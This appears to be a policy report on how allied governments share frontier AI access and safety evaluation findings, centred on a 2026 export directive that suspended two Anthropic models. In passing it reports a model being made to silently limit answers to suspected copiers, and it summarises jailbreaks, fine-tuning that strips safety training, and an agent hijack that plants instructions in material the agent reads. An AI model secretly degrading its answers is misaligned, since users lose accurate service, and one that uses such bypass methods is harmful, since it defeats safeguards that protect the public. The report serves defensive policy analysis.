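# Sharing dangerous AI capabilities and safety findings among allies without proliferation

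## What allies can share, and what proliferation means for AI

In AI policy, allied sharing means giving a chosen partner state, or particular bodies within it, access or information that the public does not get. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, because some of them can help a user break into computer networks or, their makers fear, develop a biological weapon. Allies cannot defend themselves against a capability they don't know about, but a state or company that tells an ally everything creates one more place from which the secret can leak.

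Software security is a clear example. Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, searches computer code for flaws faster and more widely than people can. Attackers who run it before defenders do can exploit flaws that the defenders could have repaired. Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave it to selected technology and security companies and to US government agencies. In early June 2026 the European Union negotiated access for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes this arrangement and adds that such a tool helps defenders only if their access to it stays reliable.

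The opposite worry is proliferation, a term borrowed from nuclear policy. It means the spread of a dangerous capability to actors the sharer did not intend to have it. This includes the partner itself, if what it receives would let it build the capability alone.

### Access, findings and techniques

Allies can share access to a model, the results of testing it, or techniques for making models safe.

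Access to an AI model comes in degrees. Engineers train a modern model on large amounts of data, which produces the model weights, a huge set of numbers that a computer uses to turn a question into an answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Yet the weights are computer files, and anyone with a copy and the machines to run it can use and alter the model without its maker.

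Bengio and colleagues rank levels of access to a model. At the lowest level, nobody outside the company can use it. Higher levels let people use it through an app, then send it requests from their own software, then fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples) through a service. Above those, the company hands over the weights, and at the highest level it also hands over the training code and data. Hosted access means any use in which the weights stay on the maker's servers, where the maker can monitor, limit or end that use.

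Hosted models usually have safeguards against misuse. Some are in the weights, such as training that makes the model refuse to write a cyberattack. Others surround the model, such as filters that check its outputs. These safeguards also hinder defenders, who ask about the same flaws as attackers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* reports critics' complaints that Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos 5, refused every cybersecurity query and sent users to weaker models. The usual remedy is trusted access, which gives vetted users a hosted model with fewer safeguards than the public version. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, cites OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber as an example.

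An evaluation is a systematic test, before or after release, of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) run evaluations for their governments. A government can share the results with an ally without giving it access to the model, and the ally can start repairing its own systems. Detailed results may also help attackers, because a record of the exact prompts that defeat a safeguard shows them how to defeat it.

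Alignment techniques are methods for making a model pursue the aims its developers intend, and safeguard techniques are methods for blocking misuse. Allies can share both through papers, code or advice from people who have done the work, and partners can apply them to their own models.

Some proposals for international bodies already separate these things. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) assigned spreading access to one hypothetical organisation and safety research to another. They expected that the access body would struggle to distribute widely a technology that also has harmful uses, and that the research body might not get enough access to models. The second problem limits how cleanly anyone can separate the three. Testers need a model to test, so a government that wants an ally's findings generally has to arrange some access first.

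### Leakage, onward transfer and learning to build

In theft or leakage, an outsider gets the secret from a partner who meant to keep it, for example when a spy copies the weights, an intruder reads a test report or an employee talks. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though they mention other break-ins at leading AI companies, including one into Microsoft's email systems. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none has happened, because a careful thief leaves no public trace. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), security at the AI companies themselves did not then meet the standard that would probably stop criminal syndicates or disloyal insiders, let alone the best state hackers.

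Sharing with an ally therefore adds to a risk that already exists at home. One measure of the added risk is the leak rate, the number of unauthorised disclosures per person with access per year. If the rate stays constant, doubling the number of people with access doubles the expected number of leaks. Compartmentalisation reduces what any one leak reveals by giving each person or partner only the part of the secret their task needs.

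Proliferation can happen without theft, when a partner government deliberately passes a finding to another ally or a model to a contractor, perhaps for good reasons and with full authority under its own law. Intelligence services guard against this with originator control, the rule that a recipient may not pass information on without the supplier's consent. The rule depends on the recipient keeping its promise. Breaking that promise does more harm with model weights than with most documents, because a copy of the weights gives its new holder the whole capability.

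A partner's ability to build its own version is harder to detect, because nothing has to leave the partner's hands. Its engineers learn which methods work, or only that something is possible, and then build it themselves. Hosted access can also help them through distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". A user who collects enough answers from a hosted model can train an imitation of it. Anthropic was so worried about this that it had Fable 5 silently limit its responses to users suspected of trying to replicate the company's technology. The Council on Foreign Relations article says Anthropic apologised on June 11, 2026, after the practice came to light.

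A government that helps a friendly state learn to build a dangerous AI capability may welcome a stronger ally and still dislike having one more government that can lend, sell or lose that capability. Whether this does harm depends largely on what the ally would have managed anyway. Bengio and colleagues discuss a test for publicly released models that also works well here. The test is marginal risk, which is how much danger a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. By that test, helping an ally that is about to build a system anyway adds little risk. But they also warn that small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one. A government with many allies could make that mistake by deciding on each of them separately.

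The same reasoning applies to time. Lead time is how long a capability would stay out of others' hands if nothing leaked. A leak late in that period harms the holder less than an early one.

### What the sharer can take back

A company that hosts a model can revoke access to it. The company can close an account, lower a usage limit, or fix a faulty safeguard for every user at once. It can also withdraw a model entirely, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when a US government order against foreign access led it to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all customers.

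Model weights are hard to recall once they have been copied. Bengio and colleagues note that websites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a published model, which hinders casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded it can keep it and pass it on. The developer also cannot make those people install a fix. Lending an ally a single guarded copy is safer than putting the weights on the public internet, but the lender has no sure way to check that the ally returned or deleted every duplicate.

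Safeguards inside the weights do little to close the gap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) surveys experiments on removing them. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model with public weights, for under $200 of computing. Yang and colleagues did much the same with about a hundred training examples. Zhan and colleagues removed the protections from a closed model through its maker's fine-tuning service, so the higher tiers of hosted access are also vulnerable, although a maker who notices can shut the service. Some of these experiments used old models, and developers have since tried stronger defences. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering harmful material out of the training data can resist malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities. Filtering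 helps least when an ally wants a model for its dangerous skill, in order to defend against it, because the filter is meant to keep that skill out.

The sharer cannot take back findings or methods either. Once an ally has read a test report or learned a technique, the sharer can only ask it to keep the information secret. Some of this knowledge does become less dangerous. For example, a report on a software flaw is of little use to an attacker once everyone has fixed the flaw. Even when the sharer can revoke access, it regains control only over future use, and the partner keeps the answers it has already received and whatever it learned from them.

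### Who holds what

Private companies own the frontier models at issue. They hold the weights, run the servers and decide which customers get which version. RUSI describes the resulting access standards as fragmented and ad hoc, with each company setting its own tiers.

The US government has power over those companies because they are American. It can restrict exports or simply ask the companies to cooperate. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme under which Washington sees certain models before any other trusted partner does. RUSI objects that the threshold for including a model is classified, so outsiders cannot see the criteria. By July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

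Allied governments depend on OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2026 the White House asked the two companies to keep new models from the UK's AI Security Institute until US officials had checked them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the explanation "Because they're American companies." The administration reversed itself within weeks, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which drew on reporting by the Telegraph. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, welcomed the outcome but said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

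The United States also depends on its allies. Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea control important steps in making advanced chips, and the German Marshall Fund argues that no credible export regime for frontier AI can work without such countries. The EU's AI Office has the legal power to demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them. AISI has skilled testers whose findings are useful to the companies and to Washington.

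These holdings allow tiered trust, in which partners get different levels of access under stated or unstated criteria. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a tiered, US-led partnership of allied states and companies. It is modelled on the Joint Strike Fighter, a combat aircraft programme in which the United States has first access to the advanced capabilities and its allies have less. The paper also concedes that the United States may not want to share advanced AI with anyone.

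### Earlier pacts

Governments faced the same choice over radar, atomic weapons, intercepted messages and submarines. Five of the six entries below started or expanded sharing, and the other is a law that stopped it.

| Date | Arrangement | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | Tizard Mission | Britain gave the United States secret research on radar and other military technology. |
| 1943 | Quebec Agreement | Britain and the United States combined their work on the atomic bomb. |
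| 1946 | UKUSA Agreement | Britain and the United States agreed to share signals intelligence. |
| 1946 | McMahon Act | The US Congress cut off foreign access to American atomic secrets, including Britain's. |
| 1958 | US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement | The two countries resumed cooperation on nuclear weapons. |
| 2021 | AUKUS | Britain and the United States agreed to help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. |

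UKUSA grew into the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

### Two differences from the bomb

Half of these entries concern nuclear weapons, and writers on AI disagree about how much they can learn from that history. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use the analogy. She found that it can be useful even where the technologies differ, partly because a difference explains why a policy that worked for one would fail for the other. Two differences directly affect sharing.

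Running a copy of an AI model takes no scarce material. A country that obtained the design of an atomic bomb still needed enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants to produce it. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts those rare materials and complex facilities with AI models, which spread cheaply once the weights or the know-how become available. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise notes that people can copy and distribute weights without the physical constraints on fissile material. Someone who steals a model's weights therefore has the finished model rather than instructions for building one, and the owner still has the original.

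Advanced computer chips are the nearest counterpart to fissile fuel. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that states control where chips go, much as they restrict the spread of nuclear material. Such controls could slow a partner or thief who has learned the methods but must still train a new model. They do less against someone who already has the weights, because that person can skip the expensive training and rent computers to run the model. Chips are also harder to detect at a border than nuclear material because they give off no radiation. Hatz notes that even advocates of chip controls recognise that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

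AI also differs from the bomb in who owns it. The US government owned the bomb and could decide what to tell the British. Anthropic and OpenAI own their models, have foreign customers, and can make their own deals with allied governments, as Anthropic did with the EU over ENISA. The US government can block such a deal, but to offer an ally more than the company wants to give, it has to persuade the company or find a legal power to compel it. The company must also protect the weights from foreign intelligence services without a government's classified information about threats.

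## Access to models: using a capability without holding it

An ally's gains from access to a model, and the company's risks, depend on which version the ally may use, who runs the computers and who can switch them off. From most to least controlled, the arrangements are public hosted access, trusted access, a model run in a data centre on the ally's soil, and a copy of the weights.

### Public hosted access

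An ally needs no agreement to use a public model such as Fable 5, because its officials can simply open accounts. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5. When Anthropic released both on June 9, 2026, it explained that Fable 5 differs by having classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange for signs of misuse. If a request concerns hacking, biology or chemistry, or looks like part of an attempt to copy the model, a weaker model called Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A ministry therefore gets nearly the whole model for ordinary programming, but mostly gets Opus 4.8 when it looks for security flaws in its own networks.

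Anthropic can see what these users ask. It keeps all traffic with models of this class for 30 days, including that of business customers, to look for attacks spread over many requests. It has promised to log every time a person reads the data and not to train new models on it. These promises may not reassure an intelligence agency, whose questions alone could reveal what it is working on. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a planned alternative for the current public version, in which automated monitoring would run on records stored in the customer's own systems. The customer would keep its secrets, but Anthropic's investigators would presumably have fewer past records to examine.

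The filters can fail to stop jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock a specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who narrowly gets past them usually reaches nothing dangerous. Outside bug hunters spent more than 1,000 hours on the model without finding a universal jailbreak, though AISI made progress towards one in a brief first test.

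### Trusted access

An allied security team with trusted access to Mythos 5 can ask the model to find a flaw, prove that an attacker could exploit it, and write the fix. The supplier keeps the same records and controls as before, but it now has to judge the user more than the request, because a loyal engineer and a spy in the same office would make much the same requests.

Anthropic uses login rules to reduce that risk. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), members of the access programme Anthropic introduced in October must accept data retention. Members in the lowest tier have until December 15, 2026 to adopt phishing-resistant logins and stop using API keys, the codes that let a customer's software send requests to the model. Anyone who obtains a key can use it, so a key is weak evidence of who sent a request.

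A more restricted form of access gives users the model's results but doesn't let them prompt it. In August 2026 Anthropic began running Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested fix. The customer cannot ask it to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour happens when users have direct access and can steer the model towards harmful uses. Results may be enough for an ally that mainly wants its hospitals and power companies to repair their software. They are much less useful to an allied testing body that wants to learn how an attacker would use the model, because its testers need to prompt the model for harmful output.

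### A data centre on the ally's soil

Some allies would prefer the model to run inside their borders, where their own law protects the data they send it. Cloud companies already divide their services into geographical regions. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, documents an option for Mythos 5 that keeps requests within a single region.

The United States has gone further for its own agencies. On November 30, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced that vetted public-sector teams could use Mythos 5.2 in AWS GovCloud, a separate cloud region operated by US citizens. Customers there can use the model for work covered by ITAR, the US rules on exporting arms and military technical data. An ally could ask for an equivalent operated by its own citizens. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed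 signals* (2026) mentions American-backed AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Norway, but having one in Norway does not mean that Norwegians may use a restricted model there.

How much the supplier can still see depends on who administers the machines. If its own staff hold the administrator logins, it can monitor use and shut the model down from abroad. If the ally's staff hold them, the supplier relies on what those staff report and on monitoring software they might be able to disable. In both cases the weights are in a building that the ally's police can enter, so the ally's government could seize them. Foreign spies also have one more site to attack.

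Having the servers on its own soil gives the ally less independence than it might expect, because an order from Washington binds an American company wherever its servers are. The directive of June 2026 covered foreign users everywhere, so a Norwegian ministry would have lost access even to an American-run model hosted in Norway.

### A copy of the weights

An ally can escape that dependence only by holding a copy of the weights. It can then run the model on a classified network with no internet connection, retrain it on secret data and keep using it during a dispute with the supplier. But the supplier sees only what the ally chooses to report, and cannot stop misuse or undo a theft.

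Making an ally's access more reliable therefore reduces the supplier's control, and contracts can narrow this conflict but not fully remove it. A supplier might, for instance, promise notice before cutting off hosted access, which would give the ally time to find a substitute without giving it the weights. The 2026 access arrangements described below all concern hosted models.

### Distillation and the misuse of outputs

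Hosting a model does not prevent distillation, because the model's answers still leave the supplier's servers. To distil this "teacher" model, a developer writes many prompts that cover the skill it wants and records the teacher's answers, ideally with the reasoning behind them. The developer then adjusts a student model's weights to make those answers more probable, and collects more examples where the student still fails.

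How much of an ability passes to the student varies greatly. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained weaker models on ChatGPT's answers. The students picked up ChatGPT's style and improved on tasks that the copied answers covered well, but on other tasks they came hardly any closer to matching ChatGPT. The Chinese company DeepSeek had more success in 2025, using its large reasoning model R1 as the teacher. It trained a much smaller model on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions. On a 2024 American mathematics competition, the student got 72.6% of the answers right, against 79.8% for R1. DeepSeek also trained a model of the student's size by trial and error, without the worked solutions, and that model got 47%.

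DeepSeek owned the teacher and could record all of its reasoning, which a hosted service can hide from its customers. Competition problems also have short answers that a developer can check automatically, so bad examples are easy to discard. Copying a model's skill at breaking into a network may be harder, because success takes many steps on a live system. The two experiments suggest that distillation works best for a chosen skill with plenty of good examples, and much less well for reproducing everything a model can do. Both experiments are old by the standards of this field, and neither used a model in the class of Mythos.

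Anthropic said at the June launch that it had found large-scale attempts to distil its Claude models to train competing ones in authoritarian countries. It feared that the copies could circulate without safeguards, but it did not estimate how much ability they had acquired. Its classifiers send requests that look like distillation to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, so the copier collects that model's answers instead.

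The version of the model that an ally can use greatly affects what can be copied from it. Someone who distils Fable 5 gets few examples of working attacks because the filters block them, while a user with trusted access can collect them. The supplier has fewer trusted users to watch, but heavy use alone is weak evidence of distillation. Anthropic reports that one analyst at the contractor Booz Allen used Mythos Preview, the first model of the Mythos class, to review 138 code repositories in twelve days. To an automated monitor, that might look much like an attempt to harvest answers.

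Outputs can also do harm directly. A flaw that Mythos finds in a widely used program is a way into every computer running that program until the owner installs a fix. Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes verifying, disclosing and repairing such flaws as the new bottleneck in security work, so many flaws stay open for some time after a partner learns of them. Anthropic has told partners that they may generally share findings, tools and code from the programme at their own discretion. This helps other defenders, but it also means that more people can know about a flaw than have access to the model.

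An ally might also use the model to attack someone else. Chatham House cites reports that the United States already does this, with Anthropic engineers helping the National Security Agency (NSA), its signals intelligence service, use Mythos in operations against adversaries. A supplier can forbid such work in its terms and check its records for it, but it cannot tell from a request to examine a piece of software whether the user means to repair it or attack it.

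### From Project Glasswing to the June directive

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in early April 2026. It gave access to Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws in that software before other developers released models of similar strength.

OpenAI approached governments more directly. In April it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with looser cybersecurity safeguards for vetted users, and demonstrated it in Washington to about 50 federal cyber-defence staff. The same week it began briefing the other Five Eyes members to get them vetted and signed up, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*. American government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers, so OpenAI reached allied governments through an existing intelligence partnership but used its own customer checks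 to decide who got access. Axios did not say which allied agencies eventually received accounts.

On June 2, Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, many of them foreign, in more than 15 countries. These included the other Five Eyes countries and a range of European and Asian ones, according to Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners*, which cited the Financial Times. Anthropic chose the organisations based on how much damage an attack on their software could do, and each had to meet its security requirements. It estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. The EU's agreement for ENISA followed within days.

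On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon told the government. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to say that an export-control order was coming.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and switched off both models that evening for all its customers, including Americans.

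### Why a ban on foreigners shut out everyone

Anthropic explained that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time.

A cloud provider usually knows who pays for an account and roughly where a request comes from, but not the user's citizenship. A filter based on location would have blocked an American travelling in Paris and admitted a French engineer working in Seattle, whom the order also covered. Corporate accounts are harder to filter because one account can carry requests from thousands of employees, or from the customers of another product built on the model. To comply without a shutdown, Anthropic would have had a few hours on a Friday evening to check the citizenship of all these people and make its business customers do the same.

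The rule comes from American export law, which has long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. A defence contractor can comply because it knows who its engineers are and can keep some of them out of a laboratory. Restricting access in this way was harder for Fable 5, which had already been on general sale for three days.

The government may have wanted a complete shutdown anyway. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* reports that Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* stresses that the directive did not itself order a general shutdown. The accounts are compatible, because the Commerce Department already had the power to impose export controls, and banning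 foreigners from a shared service meant shutting it down for everyone.

Later arrangements avoided the problem by not relying on checks of each user's nationality. When the government restored access for some customers on June 26, it approved whole organisations. Park (2026), in *Trump Admin Clears Anthropic's Mythos AI for 100+ US Orgs*, reports that the approval covered their non-American staff. GovCloud builds the restriction into the service, which has separate machines and American operators, so nobody has to sort foreigners from Americans on a shared system.

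Allies have some reason to dislike that second solution. In June, Washington could not cut them off without also cutting off American companies and agencies, which had good reason to press for a quick settlement. A separate American service makes it easier to exclude foreigners next time, because the US government's defenders could keep working.

### How access came back

Access was restored first to Americans only. On June 26 Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 again. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) counted more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. The same day, OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it would first offer its new model GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners (Fortune, 2026). Within two weeks, Washington had restricted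 the newest models of two companies.

The government lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became available to users worldwide again on July 1. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless programming requests. The company also promised US agencies earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks.

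Foreign users of Mythos waited longer. On June 30 Anthropic said only that it was working with the government to extend access to other domestic and international partners. Constantin reports that by July the government's control over customers covered the partner lists of Glasswing and of OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, though a White House official denied that the government approves AI releases. The next version, Mythos 5.1, was again open only to a set of American organisations at launch, according to the technology site tbreak. The version of Claude Security that Anthropic offered from August was one way round this, because the announcement set no nationality limit on the business customers who could run Mythos scans.

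On October 6, Anthropic opened up direct access, merging Glasswing with an older scheme for vetted security teams and inviting applications for three tiers (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The conditions below come from the Reuters report in Claims Journal.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Defensive work such as responding to attacks and analysing malicious software | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, and researchers with a record of reporting flaws |
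| Red Team | Also authorised attacks on systems to test their defences | Organisations only |
| Specialized | Tests of safety-critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and bank transfers, with the fewest restrictions | A small group that Anthropic vets jointly with the US government, including the existing Glasswing members |

The latest version, Mythos 5.2, followed on November 9. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes access for vetted organisations through this programme and a similar one for the life sciences, with 30-day data retention by default, and sets no nationality requirement. A Dutch water company can therefore apply just as an American one can, but Anthropic decides whom to accept. The US government also has a say when the work involves a power grid. The published terms include no protection for foreign customers against another directive.

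### The case for the directive and the case against it

A New York Post report that ChinaTechNews reposted as *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) mentions government concern that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse such models. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* adds that officials reportedly feared a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos 5. If they believed that, acting quickly mattered more than acting precisely, and Anthropic could take both models offline within hours because it hosted them.

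Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was minor. In its tests, several weaker models found the same flaws that the Amazon report showed Fable 5 finding. One of those flaws came with code showing how to exploit it, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Under the marginal-risk test, the bypass therefore added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but independent cybersecurity experts also told the administration in an open letter that other leading models had the same weakness.

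A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, and that CAISI and the NSA had judged Anthropic's first repairs inadequate and made it do more. Anthropic says CAISI later agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency. Outsiders cannot determine which account is right, because the government did not publish the directive and Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the threat.

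The jailbreak also explains only the part of the order that covers Fable 5, whose filters it defeated. Mythos 5 had no such filters for its vetted users, so the technique gave them nothing new. Cutting off Mythos 5 makes more sense as a response to the suspected Chinese access, but in that case a review of its few hundred customers might have done less damage than a ban by nationality. Such a ban doesn't stop a spy who uses an American's account, and most of the foreigners who lost access were defenders whom Anthropic had already vetted.

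More than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts called for an end to the restrictions within a week. The German Marshall Fund reports that leading voices described the order as self-defeating because it pushed allies away and weakened collective defence. It also points to Chinese models as an alternative, since they reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does and American export controls cannot reach them. Constantin notes that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark in July.

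Experts at Chatham House have argued that tight controls on valuable technology will not fully prevent its spread, and that withholding a finished model does not slow the development of the next one. They add that shutting out allied safety institutes leaves everyone with less evidence about the models. The EU gained access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days, at about the time G7 leaders were discussing a "trusted partners" scheme.

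A supporter of the directive could accept the first of these points and still favour controls, because delay is useful. Glasswing rests on the same idea, since Anthropic expected a lead of 6 to 12 months and wanted defenders to use it. But the shutdown of nearly three weeks used up part of that lead while flaws stayed unfixed, and the foreign partners lost much more of it than the Americans did. The loss was probably smaller for organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models, which would include Mythos Preview, and it had described Mythos 5 as comparable to that model or somewhat stronger. ENISA was only just gaining access and may have had no earlier version to go back to.

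Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models. It objected to how the government had acted, and asked for a process set out in statute and based on technical facts. To reduce the room for dispute, it began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique, as Anthropic describes it, would score low on at least the first measure. If Washington shared the score, an agreed scale would let an allied government see why Washington had cut off a model and judge whether the reason was good enough.

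## Evaluation results and warnings about dangerous findings

When a government shares a model's test results with an ally, how much it gives away depends on how much detail it includes. Evaluation results can range from a single sentence stating that the model can break into company networks to a folder of the attacks the model wrote.

### The layers of a result

An evaluation result has five layers, which the table below shows for two imaginary tests. In the cyber test, a model tries to take control of a copy of a company's network. In the biological test, untrained people attempt a difficult laboratory procedure with a model's advice. Elicitation means drawing out an ability that a model does not show when simply asked.

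| Layer | Cyber test | Biological test |
|---|---|---|
| Bare fact | The model can take over the network | The model can guide a novice through work that normally needs a specialist |
| Performance and cost | How often it succeeds, how long it takes, and the price of each attempt | How many more novices succeed with the model than with a search engine |
| Test set | The copied network and the flaws in it | The tasks and questions, with experts' answers |
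| Elicitation method | The prompts, software tools and number of retries | The prompts that got past refusals and kept the advice accurate |
| Harmful output | The working attack | The corrected procedure |

The bare fact gives a defender a reason to act. A bank that hears about the cyber test can repair its systems sooner, and a health ministry that hears about the biological test can press companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers more carefully. But an attacker who hears the same fact learns that an attempt is worth making and which model to aim for. In 2026 this helps would-be hackers little, because anyone who reads the news knows that frontier models can hack. It helps attackers more when nobody outside the testing team suspected the ability.

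Performance and cost figures help a defender decide how much to spend. If the model can take over the network for $50 of computing, every small firm is a likely target, but at $5 million only governments and the richest criminals would try it. In the biological test, the comparison with a search engine measures how much risk the model adds. Attackers gain less from such figures, though a rival government can use them to see how far its own models lag.

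The test set is most useful to an allied tester, who can run it on the same model to check the claim, or on other models to see whether they are dangerous too. But the questions may end up in the training data of later models, which then score well from memory. The set is also well suited to training a model to do the dangerous tasks, because it includes a way of scoring the answers. Testers can share the cyber set fairly safely if they planted the flaws themselves. The biological set is riskier because an attacker could study the experts' answers directly.

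An ally that isn't given the elicitation method may repeat the test with plain prompts, get a much lower score, and conclude that the warning was exaggerated. But the method is also the part of the finding that an attacker can reuse most widely, since prompts that draw out one attack will often draw out others. The maker of a hosted model can block the prompts once it knows them, but it cannot block them on a stolen copy of the weights.

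Cyber and biological results differ most in the last layer. The company that maintains a vulnerable program needs the working attack, or something close to it, to write and test a fix. Once its customers have installed the fix, the attack is nearly harmless and the testers can publish it. Hardly any defenders need the corrected biological procedure, and no later fix can make it safe to release. A cyber tester therefore has a good reason to give the harmful output to one carefully chosen recipient, while a biological tester should usually keep it in the building or destroy it.

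### What the British and American testers exchange

AISI and CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, agreed to work together in April 2024. By the end of that year they had jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, describes a later round in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). The two institutes looked for security problems in both companies' systems, and the companies made fixes.

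The companies gave more detail in their own posts. OpenAI said that CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but CAISI combined them with a hijacking technique, which plants instructions in material the agent reads, and took over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. For AISI's work on the safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave it access to unreleased safeguard prototypes and versions of its models with some protections removed. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports. Anthropic said that it had restructured its safeguards because of one jailbreak the government testers found.

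In that round, the institutes gave the elicitation methods to the companies, which could fix the problems. After the repairs, the public got only the basic facts and a few figures. This worked partly because a single company was responsible for each flaw and could fix it quickly.

The American half of the partnership became less public in June 2026. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Trump administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out that month's executive order. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, who expected CAISI to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order assigned a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing.

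The instruction came amid worry that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That worry is a good reason to withhold elicitation methods and harmful outputs, but a weaker one to withhold the bare facts and scores, which help defenders more than attackers. Britain could still ask CAISI for results through the partnership between the two countries' institutes, but governments without such a partnership lost an official source of information about American models.

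### The international network's joint tests

A wider group of governments also tests models together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

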